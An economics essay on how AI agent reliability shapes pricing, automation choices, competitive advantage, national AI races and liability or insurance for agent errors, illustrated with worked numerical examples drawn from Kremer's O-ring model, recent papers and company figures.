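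The premium a seller can charge for an AI model, however, depends on how good the next-best model is. On a ten-step job worth $1,000, a model with 99% quality per step produces about $305 more than one with 95%, and a buyer would pay up to that much extra for it. If a rival reaches 98.5%, the difference shrinks to about $45, and the seller can charge only that much more than the rival, even though the model's work is as valuable to the buyer as before.

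Kremer assumes that quantity can't replace quality, since two mediocre chefs don't make one good one. With AI, it sometimes can, as when voting among repeated calls to a cheap model solved the million-move puzzle. Where voting works or results are easy to check, a buyer can make up for a weaker model by running it more times, so the premium for a better model falls. The premium should hold up best where results are hard to check, but sellers will also find it hardest to prove there that their model is better.

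Kremer also assumes that firms care only about averages. A *q* of 0.95 can describe a worker who always leaves a small flaw or one who ruins the product one time in twenty. Someone who insures the product, or whose patients depend on it, will care a great deal about the difference.

In a second version of Kremer's model, the firm can spot a mistake after each stage and stop work on a spoiled item. The best workers should then do the last stages, as when Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas and he painted the face and hands. Suppose a job has two stages that cost $100 each, and one worker succeeds 90% of the time and the other 99%. A finished product costs $213 on average if the weaker worker goes first and $223 if the weaker worker goes last, because more of the failures then happen after the firm has paid for both stages. This gives firms a reason to use AI for early drafts and keep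 their most dependable people, or most expensive model, for the end.

### When AI takes over part of a job

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies Kremer's idea to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend more time on the rest and do them better.

A made-up example shows how strong this effect can be. Someone spends two hours on each of four tasks and does each to 80% quality, so the product keeps 41% of its full value. If a machine takes over one task, the person has 40 more minutes for each of the others. If that raises their quality to 90%, the product keeps 73% of its full value multiplied by the machine's quality. Ignoring the machine's cost, it is then worth using as long as its quality is above 56%, even though the person would have done the same task to 80%.

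A firm may therefore gain from an AI that is clearly less reliable than its staff. This is another reason assistants have spread faster than unattended agents, which save no one any time if a person has to stand by.

The people who do the remaining tasks can also gain. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, an essay on the same research, Gans gives the example of a lawyer who no longer reviews documents and can take more care over strategy. If AI does nine of the ten tasks in a $1,000 job at 90% quality per task, the person doing the last task adds $58 by raising their own quality from 80% to 95%. If the AI's quality is 99% per task, the same improvement adds $137. Part of the profit from more reliable AI could go to whoever does the remaining task, for as long as AI can't do it.

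Gans and Goldfarb also find that firms may adopt tools in bundles, because automating one task changes how much they gain from automating the next. Demirer, Horton and Immorlica (2026) similarly conclude in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* that a firm may give AI a step that people do better, because the steps on either side are already automated. Suppose the AI does the step for $6, including the cost of its mistakes, and a person does it for $4. If handing the work over and back costs another $3, the AI is cheaper. They also find that firms tend to use AI on neighbouring steps, which fits the theory, although those steps may simply be alike and equally easy for AI.

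A better model may therefore bring its seller little new business until it is good enough to take over a whole sequence of steps, when it may bring in a lot at once. A company that can supply the entire sequence, including the connections between steps, has an advantage over one that is slightly better at a single step. But most of this is theory, and neither paper measures how long such an advantage lasts.

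### Dependability built in operation

Some reliability comes with the model. If a new model detects its own mistakes more often, every customer benefits on the day of release, and rivals can train their models to do the same. The rest has to be built during use, from records of past failures, tests based on those failures, and connections to a company's own systems and rules.

A newcomer would find a lead in reliability harder to match than a lead in capability, because finding rare failures takes many tasks. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that happens once in 10,000 tasks, a firm needs to run about 30,000. That takes a month if its agents do 1,000 tasks a day, but a newcomer doing 20 a day would need about four years. The newcomer can buy the same model in the meantime, but it can't buy the other firm's list of failures.

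Switching suppliers also costs the customer money. Suppose a firm would save $200,000 a year with a cheaper rival but would have to spend $500,000 to repeat its tests and reconnect its systems. Switching pays off only if the saving lasts more than two and a half years, which is a long time in a market where the best model changes every few months.

This advantage may belong to the customer rather than the model's developer. A customer that keeps the records and writes the tests can run those tests on a rival's model and find out within days whether to switch. Tests that make the customer dependable therefore also make the developer easy to replace. The developer gets the advantage only if it keeps the records itself and customers can't take them when they leave.

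The evidence that how a model is operated matters is reasonably good. For example, GPT-6 Astra's score in financial modelling doubled with a different scaffold. Skill in operating models also seems scarce. Jackson cites a 2026 survey by the consulting firm Deloitte, in which only one in five companies already using AI had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. Deloitte sells advice on AI governance, so it has an interest in finding that companies need help with it.

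The evidence that this advantage lasts is much weaker. Software can leak, and rivals have been able to read Claude Code's source code since March 2026. Yet Khaleej Times reports that Anthropic's revenue in the following three months was almost 15 times as high as a year earlier. This could mean the company's strength lies in something harder to copy than code. It could equally mean that demand was growing fast enough to hide a loss of customers to imitators.

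Better models can also make a firm's records of past failures worthless. A firm may spend a year writing rules for 200 known failures, then find that the next model fixes 150 of them and introduces 30 new ones. The firm still has the tests it needs to find the new failures, but a newcomer has much less to catch up on. A lasting advantage seems more likely in driverless cars, where Waymo's years of driving remain useful because the task hardly changes. Office agents haven't been in wide use long enough to provide a comparable case. Vendors who say their experience can't be copied may be right, but they have a commercial interest in saying so.

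### Absorbing the accidents

Jackson assumes that AI accidents will keep happening, as the theory of normal accidents suggests. He describes the competition between nations as five races: to develop AGI, to use AI throughout the economy, to dominate the world market for it, to gain military power from it, and to avoid a large-scale disaster. Reaching advanced AI first is only a short early stage. In the longer competition that follows, a nation's advantage depends on how much benefit remains after subtracting the losses from accidents.

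He sketches four futures. All of them assume that advanced AI brings large benefits, and only the costs differ. In his example, the runner-up gets AI later than the winner but suffers accident costs that are 5% lower, and neither side's costs change over time. If the yearly benefit is *b*, the winner's yearly cost is *c*, the runner-up's costs are lower by a fraction *r*, and the head start is *T* years, the runner-up catches up after

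$$t=T\left(1+\frac{b-c}{rc}\right)$$

years, as long as the winner is making a net gain. The table applies this to a benefit of $100 a year and a head start of two years. The costs are illustrative and are not Jackson's.

| Jackson's scenario | Accidents | Winner's cost | Winner's net | Runner-up's net | Runner-up ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant net benefit | Occasional and mostly local | $20 | $80 | $81 | After 162 years |
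| Small net benefit | Larger or more frequent | $95 | $5 | $9.75 | After 4 years |
| Small net cost | Frequent, spreading between firms and countries | $103 | −$3 | $2.15 | From the start |
| Significant net cost | Near-catastrophic and repeated | $200 | −$100 | −$90 | From the start, but both lose |

Jackson's central claim, that a small edge in resilience can decide who leads in the long run, holds only when accidents cancel out nearly all of the benefits. Even if accidents consumed half of the benefits, the runner-up would need 42 years to catch up. Jackson wrote in July 2026 that the accidents so far had done fairly little damage and had mostly hurt the organisations that caused them. This matches his first scenario, in which speed matters far more than resilience.

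The example also gives the runner-up the same benefits as the winner. If the winner's AI speeds up its own research, its benefits will grow in the meantime, and a 5% saving on accidents won't close the gap. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out advantages of coming second that Jackson mentions. A latecomer can learn from the winner's mistakes and doesn't carry the debts the winner ran up in the sprint.

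His argument is therefore best understood as a case for insurance against the worse futures. He finds that the United States and China both include risk management in their AI plans, but that neither presents it as a way to get ahead. Michael Mazarr, another RAND researcher, similarly suggests in a RAND podcast (2026) that the nations that best handle social upheaval may be the ones that thrive.

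AI companies have already lost time to accidents. If a two-week pause in training stops all progress, and horizons double every 89 days, a developer's horizon ends up about 10% shorter than it would have been. That loss is small compared with a six-month lead, but OpenAI's pause in September had no fixed end.

### Who pays for the mistakes

Resilience is profitable only for a firm that bears the cost of its own accidents. Suppose the winner in the second scenario bears $35 of its $95 in costs and third parties bear the rest. If the runner-up's costs are 5% below that $35, the runner-up needs 76 years to catch up instead of four. Liability law therefore helps determine whether companies gain from being careful. CNAS recommends that legislators settle in advance who is liable for AI incidents, rather than leave it to the courts, and that governments help develop a market for AI insurance. Developers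 will gain more from making models dependable if the law makes them bear the cost of accidents, while firms that use agents will spend more on tests, checks and limits if the cost falls on them.

A seller could also volunteer to pay for its agent's errors. Suppose each error costs the customer $500. A seller whose agent makes one error in 1,000 tasks could cover them for an average of 50 cents a task, while a seller whose agent makes one in 100 would pay $5 a task. Such a guarantee would be much better evidence of reliability than a benchmark score, because a seller that exaggerated would lose money. The guarantees that software companies commonly offer promise that a service will be online, but don't cover errors such as paying the wrong person.

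The seller or its insurer needs records of thousands of tasks to price an agent that rarely fails. This is one way an operating history could become a lasting advantage.

Insuring AI is harder than insuring most things, because copies of one model can all fail together. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million to an agent's mistake. If the mistakes are independent, the insurer will pay out between $70 million and $130 million in nearly every year. If they all come from one fault in a model that every firm uses, it will pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the remaining year. The average is $100 million a year in both cases, but only a very large insurer could survive a $10 billion payout.

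Big developers may have an advantage because they can better afford to cover customers' losses from agents' mistakes. Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, and in 2025 it absorbed a $1.5 billion legal settlement, equal to a third of that year's revenue. A small firm that installs agents for hospitals couldn't absorb a loss that large, however good its records are. The settlement was unrelated to agents' mistakes, though, and a company that can pay for its customers' losses may still refuse to.

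It isn't clear how much buyers will pay for reliability. CNAS expects companies and governments to be more cautious buyers than consumers, who often can't judge the risks. This is plausible, and its paper draws on dozens of interviews, but it doesn't measure what anyone pays. Kremer notes that clothes with slight imperfections sell at half price, but shoppers can see those flaws. Buyers who can't tell a reliable agent from an unreliable one have no reason to pay more for the reliable one.

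According to Anthropic's filing, more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies, each brought it at least $100,000 in revenue in the year to 30 September 2026. This doesn't show whether they will remain customers. $100,000 is less than many single employees cost such a company in a year, and it could come from a few teams trying out a coding assistant that they could drop next month.

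The figures also don't show whether the incidents of 2026 drove customers away. The half-year accounts end in June, before the pauses of August and September. The count of large customers runs to the end of September, but it includes any company that spent enough during the year, even one that left in August. Accounts for the second half of 2026 will be the first that could show a loss of customers, and only if it is large enough to be visible despite the growth.
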